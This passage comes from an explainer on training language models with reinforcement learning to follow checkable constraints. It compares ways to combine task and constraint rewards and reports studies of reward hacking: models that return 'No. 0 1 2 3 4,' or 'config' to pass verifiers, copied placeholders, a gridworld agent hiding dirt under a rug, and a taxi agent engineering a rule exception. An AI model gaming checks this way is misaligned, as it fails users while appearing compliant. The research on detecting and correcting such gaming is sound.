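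Later recipes give constraints a similar place. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two mixtures of roughly 260,000 prompts each. Instruction-following makes up 19% of the first and 21% of the second, code 22% of both, and maths 23% and 28%. The developers limited multiple-choice questions to 9% of one mixture and 4% of the other because they had found that too many can make instruction-following worse. This suggests that a mixture's effect depends on its other tasks as well as on how many constraint prompts it contains.

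NVIDIA has trained models both on mixtures of tasks and in separate stages. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes the company's first run to train on all of its environments (sets of tasks with their own verifiers) at once, and *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) lists instruction following among them, alongside maths, coding, search and tool use. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) extends the approach to 21 environments, then adds a stage for software engineering and another based on human preferences.

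*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trains the model on constraints in a separate stage. Its developers started with 56,000 synthetic prompts with one to ten constraints each, found the set noisy, and kept 40,000. They then made 60,000 more by adding constraints to requests from real users. This separate stage lets developers tune the reward and data for constraints alone, but later stages could weaken the model's skill at following them.

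*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports that an instruction-focused training run, labelled RL-Constraints, raised another NVIDIA model's score from 74.8 to 81.2 on tasks that test whether it retains instructions, with a 95% interval for the gain of 2.9 to 10.3 points. On 402 tasks with complex instructions, the score rose from 59.2 to 66.8, and the trained model did better than the original on 107 tasks and worse on 61.

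## How can the two rewards be combined so that neither swamps the other?

The published recipes reward correct answers on some prompts and following constraints on others. When one request contains both a task and a constraint, developers need a rule for combining the two results into one reward. In the formulas below, *T* is 1 if a rollout solves the task and 0 otherwise, and *K* is 1 if it follows the constraint and 0 otherwise.

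### Separate prompts for separate rewards

Xu writes the objective for a mixture of prompts in a form that simplifies to

$$J = \sum_{k} m_k\, \mathbb{E}_k[R_k]$$

where *m<sub>k</sub>* is the share of prompts of kind *k*, *R<sub>k</sub>* is the reward for that kind, and 𝔼<sub>k</sub> is the model's average over them. Developers set the emphasis by changing the shares, as they did for Olmo 3. No response earns both rewards, so nobody has to decide how many kept word limits are worth one correct answer.

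The weakness shows up on a maths problem with a word limit. If only the maths reward applies, the model gets no reward for keeping to the limit and does best by ignoring it whenever that improves its chance of a correct answer. Xu also points out that the model isn't told what kind of prompt it has and must infer this from the text, so the objective doesn't settle what the model should do with a prompt that resembles two kinds. Xu's analysis assumes that the model combines the rewards into a single "effective reward" that depends on the text so far, but the developers don't choose how it combines them.

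### Adding the rewards or multiplying them

The simplest way to use both rewards on one prompt is a weighted sum:

$$R = w_T\,T + w_K\,K$$

The alternative is a gate, which withholds the task-success reward when a rollout breaks the constraint:

$$R = T \times K$$

The table shows both methods applied to the four rollouts from the first section, with weights of 1 in the sum. The advantages are again the rewards minus the group mean.

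| Rollout | Task solved | Constraint kept | Sum | Advantage | Gate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| B | yes | yes | 2 | +1 | 1 | +0.75 |
| C | no | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| D | no | no | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.25 |

With equal weights, A and C score the same, although A solved the task by disobeying and C obeyed without solving it, so training neither encourages nor discourages either one. To break the tie, a developer must decide which failure is worse. A weight below 1 on the constraint favours A, and a weight above 1 favours C.

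The sum does still provide a signal when every rollout solves the task or every rollout fails.

The gate has no weight to tune, and it gives no reward to a model that keeps to the word limit but gets the maths wrong. But it treats A, C and D alike, so a near miss teaches the model no more than a complete failure. It also makes rewards rare. If a model solves the task in 20% of its rollouts and keeps the constraint in 20%, and the two are independent, only 4% of rollouts earn a reward, and about half of all groups of 16 contain no reward at all. The Laguna developers had this problem with over half of their coding tasks.

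### Normalizing each reward separately

In a weighted sum of rewards, the weights don't reliably determine how much each reward influences training. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning music into programs, points out that when developers normalize only after adding the rewards, the reward that varies most can dominate the result, whatever balance the weights were meant to set.

Suppose a verifier scores the task from −3 to 3 and the format as 0 or 1. Of four responses, A and B get 3 for the task, C and D get −3, and only B and C use the right format, so the sums are 3, 4, −2 and −3. After GRPO's normalization, A's advantage is +0.82 and B's is +1.15. A's advantage is less than a third lower than B's despite the broken format, although both rewards nominally have a weight of 1.

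Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, propose normalizing each reward within the group before adding them:

$$A_i = w_T\,\frac{T_i - \text{mean}(T)}{\text{std}(T)} + w_K\,\frac{K_i - \text{mean}(K)}{\text{std}(K)}$$

A final step rescales the results across the batch, so the updates don't grow as developers add more rewards. In the example, the advantages before this step are 0 for A, +2 for B, 0 for C and −2 for D. The format now counts as much as the task, whatever scale each verifier uses.

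Their main argument is that normalizing the summed rewards loses information. If two rollouts each receive two rewards of 0 or 1, and their totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. It gives the same advantages if the totals are 0 and 2, although the second rollout satisfied both conditions instead of one. Normalizing each reward separately before adding them gives −1.41 and +1.41 in the second case.

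Separate normalization doesn't break the tie between A and C, however. Liu and colleagues give the example of three rollouts that each have a total reward of 1, where two earn it from the first reward and one from the second, and say their method would give them non-zero advantages. Each reward varies within the group, but each rollout's two normalized rewards are equal and opposite, so with equal weights they add up to zero. This pattern is typical when a constraint makes the task harder, and some rollouts succeed by breaking it while the rest follow it and fail.

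The method does make the weights matter in such a group. In the first section's example of the reverted edits, a bonus of 0.5 had no effect once GRPO divided by the standard deviation. If the developer instead normalizes the rewards separately and gives adherence a weight of 0.5, the advantages fall by half before the final rescaling, and at a weight above 1 they change sign.

Separate normalization can also amplify a verifier's mistakes, just as GRPO amplifies a lucky guess. In a group of 16 rollouts with a single violation, the rollout marked as violating gets an adherence value of about −3.9 and each of the others gets about +0.26, even if the verifier was wrong.

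### What happened when accuracy competed with a length limit

Liu and colleagues first compared the methods on small models learning to call software tools, with one reward for the correct call and another for the correct format. Compared with GRPO on the summed reward, separate normalization raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over five runs from 30.2% to 32.8%, and its correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were 1.7 and 0.6 points. With the summed reward but no division by the standard deviation, the smaller model never produced the correct format.

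Their second experiment is closer to the problem of constraints that make a task harder. They trained three reasoning models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. Because the limit was the same for every problem, the experiment tests how the two rewards interact rather than whether a model reads an instruction. The table gives results on AIME, a difficult maths competition for American school students.

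| Model | Measure | Before training | Summed, then normalized | Normalized separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Correct | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Correct | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Correct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Over the limit | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

All three models learned to stay within the limit, but all three became less accurate on AIME, even though training also rewarded correct answers. Normalizing the rewards separately reduced this drop in accuracy but didn't eliminate it. On the four easier benchmarks, accuracy mostly held steady or rose, so the limit seems to have hurt accuracy mainly on problems that needed long reasoning.

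The length reward can swamp the correctness reward because writing less is easier to learn than solving harder problems. In the training curves for both methods, the smallest model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 of the 500 training steps, while its correctness reward fell. Changing the weights hardly helped. With the 7B model, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by no more than 1.3 points, and the share clearly rose only at a weight of 0.25.

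Liu and colleagues had more success with a conditional reward, which pays for length only when the answer is correct:

$$R = T + w\,T K$$

With separate normalization, this raised the 7B model's AIME score from 53.1% to 57.7%, above its score before training, but the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The condition works in the opposite direction to the gate. With a weight of 1, the four rollouts score 1, 2, 0 and 0, so A still has an advantage of +0.25. The condition suits developers who regard the constraint as a preference, because it protects accuracy from the constraint and still gives a correct answer that breaks the constraint half the maximum reward.

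### Fixed penalties, and when obeying pays

A penalty subtracts a fixed amount *L* for each violation that the verifier catches:

$$R = T - L\,V$$

where *V* is the number of violations caught. If a rollout can break the constraint only once, a penalty of *L* and a bonus of *L* for keeping it are equivalent under GRPO. The rewards differ by the same constant in every rollout, and the constant disappears when the algorithm subtracts the group mean. The penalty becomes more useful when an agent can break a rule many times, because it can make five violations worse than one. It can also apply to the offending action alone, as in the method of Li and Shi, which normalizes the penalties separately from the outcome.

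Like the bonus in the discussion of Xu's argument, the penalty has to outweigh what the model gains by breaking the rule, but now the verifier may miss some violations. Let *p* be the chance of success when the model obeys, *q* the chance when it breaks the rule, and *d* the chance that the verifier catches a violation. If success earns 1 and the verifier never flags an obedient rollout, the average rewards are

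$$\text{obey: } p \qquad\qquad \text{break: } q - dL$$

so obeying pays better when

$$dL > q - p$$

The same condition applies to a weighted sum with a task weight of 1, with the adherence weight in place of *L*. Under a gate, breaking the rule earns a reward only when the attempt succeeds and the verifier misses the violation, so obeying pays better when

$$p > q(1 - d)$$

The table shows this for a rule that makes the task much harder to complete, with *q* = 0.9. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any experiment.

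| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if *p* = 0.3 | Does the gate favour obeying if *p* = 0.3? | Penalty needed if *p* = 0 | Does the gate favour obeying if *p* = 0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | above 2.4 | no | above 3.6 | no |
| 0.5 | above 1.2 | no | above 1.8 | no |
| 0.75 | above 0.8 | yes | above 1.2 | no |
| 1 | above 0.6 | yes | above 0.9 | tie |

With *p* = 0.3, the gate favours obedience when the chance of detection exceeds about 0.67. An equal-weight sum, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1, favours it above 0.6. The gate is the weaker deterrent because it removes reward only from rollouts that would have succeeded, while the penalty also applies to violations in rollouts that fail.

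The gate doesn't deter violations when the task can't be solved honestly. If *p* is 0, an obedient rollout always earns 0, the same as a rollout the verifier catches breaking the instruction. Even with perfect detection, the model therefore loses nothing by trying the forbidden route, whereas a large enough penalty still makes obeying the better choice.

Since *q* − *p* cannot exceed 1 for a right-or-wrong task, any penalty above 1/*d* gives obeying a higher average reward than breaking the rule. But if the penalty is too large, a model can do better by doing nothing than by trying to obey. Suppose a model that tries to obey succeeds 30% of the time and breaks the rule by accident 20% of the time, and the verifier catches half of those accidents. With a penalty of 4, its average reward is 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 4 = −0.1, while a model that does nothing earns 0.

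The verifier's mistakes also weaken the penalty. If it flags compliant rollouts as violations with probability *f*, the condition becomes (*d* − *f*)*L* > *q* − *p*. IFEval's strict text matching can make this mistake.

These conditions compare average rewards, so they describe which habit training should eventually favour, but they don't guarantee that the habit will appear in any rollout for training to reinforce.

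### Adjusting the penalty until violations fall

The right penalty depends on *p* and *q*, which vary between prompts and change as the model learns. A constrained objective avoids choosing the penalty in advance. The developer sets a limit *c* on the average number of violations and asks for the highest task success within it:

$$\text{maximize } \mathbb{E}[T] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[V] \le c$$

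In practice, the algorithm trains on the reward *T* − λ*V*, where the multiplier λ acts as an adjustable penalty. After each batch it compares the measured average of violations, *V̄*, with the limit:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\bar{V} - c)\big)$$

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty rises when violations are above the limit and falls when they are below it. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, traces the framework to a 1999 book by Altman and cites a 2017 method by Achiam and colleagues that aims to satisfy the limit at every update.

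In the example with *p* = 0.3, *q* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.5, suppose the limit is 5%. At first λ is 0, so the model does best by breaking the rule every time, and the verifier catches it in half of the rollouts. This is well above the limit, so λ rises until it passes 1.2 and obeying becomes better. Violations then fall below 5%, λ starts to fall, and the model may start breaking the rule again. Developers can damp this swing with small adjustments, but the best policy still changes abruptly at the threshold, as in Xu's cliff.

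The limit applies only to violations that the verifier catches. If it catches half of them, a measured rate of 5% means a real rate of 10%. The limit is also an average, so the remaining violations will be the ones that raise the chance of success most. Suppose breaking the rule raises the chance of success by 0.1 on 95% of prompts and by 0.8 on the other 5%, and the verifier still catches half of violations. A penalty just above 0.2 is enough to stop violations on the first kind of prompt, but the second kind needs a penalty above 1.6. If the model breaks the rule on every prompt of the second kind and none of the first, the measured rate is 2.5%. Training can then meet a 3% limit while the model ignores the instruction in every case where following it greatly lowers the chance of success.

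Osei's small experiment demonstrates a penalty for a known loophole. A simulated robot on a five-by-five grid has 40 steps to take four units of dirt to a bin. A sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty, so covering dirt with a rug raises the reward as much as picking it up. An agent that learned from the sensor alone covered two units and delivered none. A second agent lost 2 points each time it covered dirt, and 2 more if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended. It covered none and delivered two. Both agents finished with the same sensor reading.

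Covering dirt gains 1 on the sensor but incurs a penalty of 2, and the program detects every case, so the result agrees with the inequality above. But the penalty was fixed, because the multiplier stayed at 2.0 throughout. Osei leaves the adjustable version to future work.

The second agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from recorded demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the program overwrote the demonstrations during training and the agent's performance fell back towards that of the first agent, which suggests that the penalty alone was not enough. Both agents learned a single fixed layout.

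Osei proves that in this environment the sensor's total gain equals the number of units delivered plus the number covered or left in the robot's hands. If training stopped every episode after *c* such violations, deliveries could therefore never fall more than *c* below the sensor's gain. The second agent had a gain of 3, with two deliveries and one violation. Since it covered nothing, it must have ended the episode still carrying dirt, although Osei describes its policy as free of abandonment. The proof depends on the program recording every violation, which few verifiers for real instructions can do.

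### Giving the constraint strict priority

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on agents that follow norms, objects to penalties because a large enough gain can outweigh any finite penalty. If the task reward has no upper limit, nothing guarantees that the agent won't find a violation that gains it more reward than the penalty takes away. The objection is weaker for a task with a maximum reward of 1, where a penalty above 1/*d* is always enough, but it matters for agents that can collect rewards over a long period.

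Alcaraz also rejects multiplying the reward by zero after a violation, which is what a gate does. One objection is that zero is an improvement if the reward was negative. In the tool-calling example, where a bad call can score −3, a model that was likely to fail would gain by breaking the format. The other is that a second violation adds no penalty once the first has reduced the reward to zero. Multiplying by a fraction instead of zero brings back the original problem, because a large enough reward still outweighs the loss.

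The proposed alternative keeps the two rewards separate. Alcaraz's agent learns two value functions, each of which estimates the total that the agent can expect to accumulate if it takes a given action in a given situation. *Q<sub>R</sub>* estimates the total task reward, and *Q<sub>V</sub>* estimates the total for violations, where each violation counts as −1. To choose an action, the agent keeps only those with the highest *Q<sub>V</sub>*, then picks the one with the highest *Q<sub>R</sub>* among them.

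The thesis illustrates this with a self-driving taxi whose task is to pick up a nearby passenger. The speed limit is 50 km/h and stopping on the road is forbidden.

| Action | Task value *Q<sub>R</sub>* | Violation value *Q<sub>V</sub>* |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | −1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | −1 |

The first step removes both stopping and driving at 70, and the second chooses 50 over 30. The result would be the same even if stopping were worth a million points. In terms of the earlier calculation, breaking the rule has a violation value of −*d* and obeying has a value of 0, so obeying ranks higher whenever there is any chance of detection, even if the task can't be solved honestly.

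Under strict priority, tiny differences in violations override everything else. An action with a one in a thousand chance of an accidental violation loses to doing nothing, however useful it is. Errors in the estimates may also make the agent discard a good action over a difference between 0.999 and 0.998. Alcaraz therefore adds a version with a tolerance δ, which keeps every action whose violation value is within δ of the best and chooses among them by task value. For example, if three actions have violation values of 0, −1 and −0.2 and task values of 10, 20 and 15, strict priority picks the first and a tolerance of 0.3 picks the third. With the tolerance, however, the agent again accepts some risk of a violation in return for more reward.

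Alcaraz tested the method on small grids with eight possible actions. To apply it to language models trained with GRPO, which has no value functions because it compares finished rollouts, developers would have to train a model to predict future violations from a partly written response. It would be simpler to rank the rollouts in each group by whether they kept the constraint and then by whether they solved the task. For the four rollouts, the order is B, C, A, D, which a weighted sum also produces if the constraint has a weight above 1. But this doesn't strictly put the constraint first, because an undetected violation still counts as obedience. With a weight of 2 and a detection chance of 0.1, the expected penalty is only 0.2, so breaking the rule raises the expected reward whenever it raises the chance of success by more than that.

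In the taxi experiments, the strict agent scored 77 out of a possible 79 without breaking a rule. In another test, the version allowed one violation took a short cut across the pavement and earned more than the strict agent. A third test showed a weakness that priority can't fix. The speed limit had an exception for a taxi running late with a passenger in the evening, and waiting before the pickup carried no penalty. The agent learned to wait until evening, collect the passenger and then speed, which gave it the highest possible reward with no violations.

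Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and proposes further value functions that track whether the agent itself brought about the exception. The most elaborate version behaved as intended in all six test cases, while an agent that only maximized reward did so in one. Each case had only a handful of states, and the method needs a designer to specify which states count as goals and when each rule stops applying.

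## Can a model satisfy the constraint checker and still fail the request?

DeepSeek V4 Pro was asked for an explanation that included exactly five numbers, and it returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". This reply passes a program that counts numbers. Without the constraint, the model wrote a full explanation. Three other models rated how well each reply answered the request, and gave the full explanation 9.33 out of 10 and the five numbers 2.00.

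The example comes from *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026), which tested several frontier models (the most capable current ones) on IFBench, whose requests come from real users. Each model received two scores. Constraint satisfaction is the share of prompts on which the reply passes the verifiers. Response quality is the average rating, from 1 to 10, that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro give for how well the reply answers the request.

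Models that satisfied more constraints tended to give lower-quality responses. All of the models answered well when they received the request alone, so the low ratings don't reflect a lack of ability. The models that satisfied the most constraints also lost the most quality when the prompt included a constraint. Artificial Analysis, a widely used site that compares models, rates instruction-following only by IFBench's constraint scores, which don't measure this loss.

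Some of the loss is unavoidable, as in Pyatkin and colleagues' example of a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet. The judges also rate the reply against the request alone, so they may mark it down for oddities that the user asked for. But DeepSeek V4 Pro could have written an explanation with five numbers in it, as the limit allowed.

### How constraint training changes the answers

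*Olmo 3* released versions of its models from before and after the reinforcement learning stage. Yoon and colleagues compared three of these pairs, and in each the later version satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers. The reinforcement learning stage also trained the models on maths, code and chat, so the constraint reward may not be the only cause.

"Rewarding Language Models for Following Instructions as Well as for Completing Tasks" isolates this failure by training small models on constraints alone, using data released by Pyatkin and colleagues. The models were Qwen3 with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with and without reasoning before the answer, and the 8B Tülu 3 model after its preference stage. Across these five settings, average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100. Response quality fell in every setting, from an average of 4.51 to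 2.96.

Quality fell by 2.05 points on prompts where the model failed the constraint before training and passed it afterwards, and by 1.26 points on prompts where it passed both times. For example, a user asked what a piece of Python code does and told the model not to repeat any word more than five times. Before training, the model gave a sound explanation within the limit, which scored 7. After training, it replied with the single word "config", which scored 1.

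The verifier gives both replies the same reward. But a short reply has fewer chances to repeat a word, so writing very little probably increases reward across the training set. The IFBench results fit this explanation. Constraints on individual words produced the largest gains in satisfaction and the largest losses in quality, and replies to prompts with these constraints became much shorter.

Earlier work had found signs of the same problem. Lambert and colleagues noted that some of their 8B Tülu 3 runs reached 84.8 on IFEval, higher than the released model, but tended to do worse on other tests. After training only on constraints, Pyatkin and colleagues' model lost about 12 points on AlpacaEval, a chat test in which a language model judges the answers. Training on Tülu 3's own mixture of maths and constraints had raised the AlpacaEval score by one point.

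In an example from Pyatkin and colleagues, a user asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, and requires the answer to include several keywords and be at least 972 words long. The reply only repeats the keywords in bold.

### Evidence from maths problems

Maths answers can be checked without using a model as the judge. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on constraints alone. As training went on, the models solved fewer AIME problems, even with up to 32 attempts at each.

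After training, the models also tended to open with the word "Answer" and state a result at once instead of starting a step-by-step solution. When Wei and colleagues forced the trained models to use their earlier openings, the models solved more problems. So training had mostly changed how the models approached a problem and had not erased their ability to solve it.

When Wei and colleagues gave a maths-trained model constraint training, its maths accuracy dropped sharply. A strong penalty for drifting from the maths-trained version preserved most of the accuracy but produced the smallest gains in instruction-following.

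They also measured how often a reply was both correct and compliant. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B-Base on MathIF, the benchmark of maths problems with constraints attached.

| Training | Correct | Kept every constraint | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9% | 25.0% | 9.4% |
| Maths only | 47.2% | 25.3% | 11.8% |
| Constraints only | 37.7% | 43.1% | 14.8% |

In Wei and colleagues' experiments, constraint-only training didn't reduce overall correctness, and it produced more replies that were both correct and compliant than maths training did. But after constraint-only training, about 34% of the replies that met every constraint were correct, compared with 40% of those that broke at least one. Before training, the figures were 38% and 35%. They trained each configuration only once, so differences this small may be noise.

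*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) uses the combined figure as its main measure on MathIF, so a reply counts only if it is correct and meets every constraint. When a program can check the answer, this measure excludes replies that satisfy the constraints but fail the request. A request for an explanation or a travel brochure has no answer key, so a reward for quality needs another source of information.

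### Asking another model about quality

Pyatkin and colleagues propose adding a preference reward, which comes from a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. If *K* is the reward for keeping constraints and *S* is the preference score, the combined reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} K + 1 & \text{if } K > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ K - 0.5 & \text{if } K > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ K & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

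With one constraint, a reply that satisfies it earns a reward of 2 if the preference model scores the reply above 7, which is close to the average preference score, and 0.5 if not. A reply that breaks the constraint earns 0, so a poor answer that complies earns more than a good answer that doesn't.

| 8B Tülu 3 model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
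| Constraints only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Constraints and preference reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The preference reward prevented most of the fall on AlpacaEval. The model kept less than half of the gain on IFEval and less than a quarter of the gain on IFBench, though Pyatkin and colleagues describe the instruction-following scores as slightly lower. The run with the preference reward also used eight rollouts per prompt instead of 16, which may account for part of the difference.

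Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) argue in *IFDECORATOR* that mixing in a preference reward trades off instruction-following against general ability without removing the cause of the problem. Their alternative, IntentCheck, uses a language model to judge whether the reply does what the user wanted, ignoring surface constraints such as format. The reward is 1 only if the reply passes both IntentCheck and the other verifiers. This is the gate from the previous section, with a model's judgment in place of task success.

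Guo and colleagues wrote a separate set of trap prompts, which they call trip wires, to find out whether the model was still exploiting the verifiers. For example, when a user asks for a blog title in double angle brackets, "like <<title>>", a model that exploits the check returns "<<title>>" itself. Programs look for four known tricks: copied placeholders, empty lists, pointless repetition and copied section markers. The results are never used in the reward, so the model can't learn to evade the trip wires during training.

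When only programs checked the replies during training, the share of trap prompts on which the model used a trick peaked at 65.74%. Guo and colleagues report that IntentCheck reduced the rate of tricks from 14.53% to 7.60%. A version without IntentCheck scored 90.0% on IFEval but still had a high rate of tricks. In one case, the user asked for the sentiment of a review of a closed restaurant, in capitals and with some words in italics. The model replied "IT IS ITALIC TEXT OF TEXT IS SO TEXT OF THE DAY", with the placeholder words in italics.

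The full method raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's IFEval score from 72.64 to 83.73 and barely changed its average on 12 general tests. The result depends on the judge. With a 7B judge instead of the 32B one, the IFEval score was 81.89 and the general average fell by 2.25 points. Guo and colleagues also removed maths, code and logic prompts from the training data because they had no reference answers for them. Leaving these prompts in lowered the general average by 4.78 points compared with the full method, so IntentCheck could not replace the missing reference answers. The trip wires detect only the tricks on their list, so they miss replies that are simply too short, such as "config".

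### Using the model's own probabilities

Yoon and colleagues get a quality signal without a judge. They start from Bayes' rule, a basic formula of probability. If *x* is the request, *c* is the constraint and *y* is the reply, then

$$p(y \mid x, c) = \frac{p(c \mid x, y)\; p(y \mid x)}{p(c \mid x)}$$

The left side is the probability of the reply given both the request and the constraint. On the right, *p*(*c* | *x*, *y*) is the probability that the reply meets the constraint, which a verifier can check. Constraint-only training leaves out the other factor in the numerator, *p*(*y* | *x*), which is the probability of the reply given the request alone. The denominator is the same for every reply. The reply "No. 0 1 2 3 4," has a perfect *p*(*c* | *x*, *y*) but a very low *p*(*y* | *x*), because hardly any explanation looks like that.

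The paper estimates the missing factor by showing the starting model only the request and averaging the log-probability it assigns to each token of the reply. For Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning, constraint-only training lowered this average from −1.50, a typical probability of about 22% per token, to −5.91, or about 0.3%.

Adding a bonus for high likelihood created a new form of reward hacking. The model learned to write long, repetitive replies because repeated phrases are easy to predict. Average log-likelihood rose to −0.68, and average length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens. Quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, lower than after constraint-only training.

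Their solution, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), gives the bonus only within a range. Before training, the starting model writes one reply to each prompt with its constraints and one without them. The log-likelihood of the reply written with the constraints is the lower bound, ℓ<sub>0</sub>, and that of the other reply is the upper bound, ℓ<sub>1</sub>. Both are calculated against the request alone. For a new reply with log-likelihood ℓ, where *K* is now the share of constraints kept, the reward is

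$$R = \begin{cases} K & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ K + \alpha & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } K > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with a bonus α of 0.1 in the main experiments. A reply below the range may answer the request worse than the model did before training, so it gets no bonus. A reply above the range is more predictable than the model's natural answer, which may be a sign of repetition, so it earns nothing. If the lower bound happens to exceed the upper one, replies earn *K* up to ℓ<sub>1</sub> and nothing above it.

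To compare the methods, suppose the request is to explain how vaccines work using exactly five numbers, and the range is −1.5 to −1.0. The log-likelihoods are invented, and the table assumes that the preference model and IntentCheck both detect a bad answer.

| Reply | Log-likelihood | Verifier only | With preference reward | With IntentCheck | CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full explanation with five numbers | −1.2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.1 |
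| B: five numbers and nothing else | −5.0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| C: full explanation without numbers | −1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D: five numbers and one phrase repeated | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

CALIF separates A from B by only 0.1. The average CALIF reward in this group is 0.525, so training would still reinforce B. The bonus has more influence when every reply in the group satisfies the same constraints, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which then magnifies even a tiny difference. This may explain why quality held up with every bonus that Yoon and colleagues tried, from 0.001 to 1.

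Both bounds are necessary. Qwen3-1.7B's quality fell to 2.16 without the lower bound, the same as after constraint-only training, and to 3.51 without the upper bound.

### What CALIF gains and gives up

The table gives the averages over the five small-model settings.

| Training | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Constraints only | 44.93 | 2.96 |
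| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

CALIF kept quality at its starting level but achieved only about 43% of the gain in constraint satisfaction. Some of the missing gain came from replies like "config", so losing it does not hurt the user. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model worked less well. When Yoon and colleagues made the penalty strong enough to preserve Qwen3-1.7B's quality, constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.22 to 23.00, while CALIF reached 28.78.

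They also tested the models on AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, which score replies against detailed rubrics covering content and style as well as format. The three benchmarks provide nine measures, or 45 comparisons across the five settings. CALIF beat the starting model in 40 of them, and constraint-only training did so in 14. Nine of those 14 came from the two settings in which the model reasons before it answers.

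ComplexBench's measure of usefulness and factual accuracy fell in all five settings after constraint-only training, in one case from 51.09 to 40.93. With CALIF it rose slightly in two settings and fell slightly in three, so CALIF seems to preserve usefulness more than improve it. Constraint-only training still scored higher than CALIF on the format measure in four settings, which is unsurprising because format is closest to what the verifiers checked.

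A judge model remains a reasonable alternative. Yoon and colleagues gave the same bonus to replies that a 30B model rated above average. In both settings they tested, this produced higher quality but lower constraint satisfaction than CALIF. CALIF did better on most of the rubric measures, and it doesn't require a second model.

GPT-5.6 Sol, not people, rated the quality of the trained models' replies. It also compared CALIF's replies directly with those from constraint-only training, and CALIF's had a win rate of 78.1%, counting ties as half. The largest model in these experiments had 8 billion parameters, and average quality was below 5 even before training. A frontier model that already answers well has more quality to lose from constraint training, but it would also give CALIF better reference replies. CALIF assumes that the starting model answers the request well, and an unusual reply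 that is better than anything the starting model would write can fall below the range and miss the bonus.

CALIF also does little when a good answer and a constraint conflict. On a prompt with five constraints, a good answer that satisfies four scores 0.9, including the 0.1 bonus, while an empty reply that satisfies all five scores 1. The bonus would have to exceed 0.2 for the good answer to score higher.

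## Does training on some checkable constraints teach others?

Models trained on some kinds of checkable constraint also improve on kinds they were not trained on, but by less than on the kinds they were. The gain depends on how closely the new constraints resemble the old ones. Most of the evidence comes from IFBench, the benchmark that Pyatkin and colleagues built to measure this.

### Why high IFEval scores were misleading

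By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored over 80% on IFEval. But its 25 types of constraint are public, and developers had been training on them. The report on NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, for example, describes adding IFEval's constraint types to synthetic instructions to make training data. A high score could therefore mean that a model follows instructions well in general, or only that it has been trained on the constraints in the test, such as avoiding commas.

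To separate the two, Pyatkin and colleagues put together 58 new types of constraint and kept them for testing. Some came from people who use language models, and the researchers wrote others to cover skills such as counting, copying and formatting. One requires words whose lengths are all prime numbers, and another requires a ratio of two statements for every question. Each of the 300 test prompts combines a real user's request with one or two of these constraints, and human annotators checked that the constraints suited the request. The researchers wrote a separate set of 29 types for training, called IFTrain.

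GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B all scored below 50% on IFBench, which keeps IFEval's task and scoring but changes the constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval. The comparison probably overstates the overfitting, because they also chose the new constraints to be hard. Even a model that had seen neither benchmark would write in lower case more reliably than in words of prime length.

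### What the ablations found

Pyatkin and colleagues then varied the training data one feature at a time, mostly starting from the 8B Tülu 3 model after its preference training.

**Constraints per prompt.** Models did better after training on prompts with up to five or six constraints than with up to three. The best IFBench scores came from training on more than one constraint per prompt. This may be because combinations add variety. The 25 IFEval types and the 29 in IFTrain make 1,431 possible pairs, before conflicting pairs are removed.

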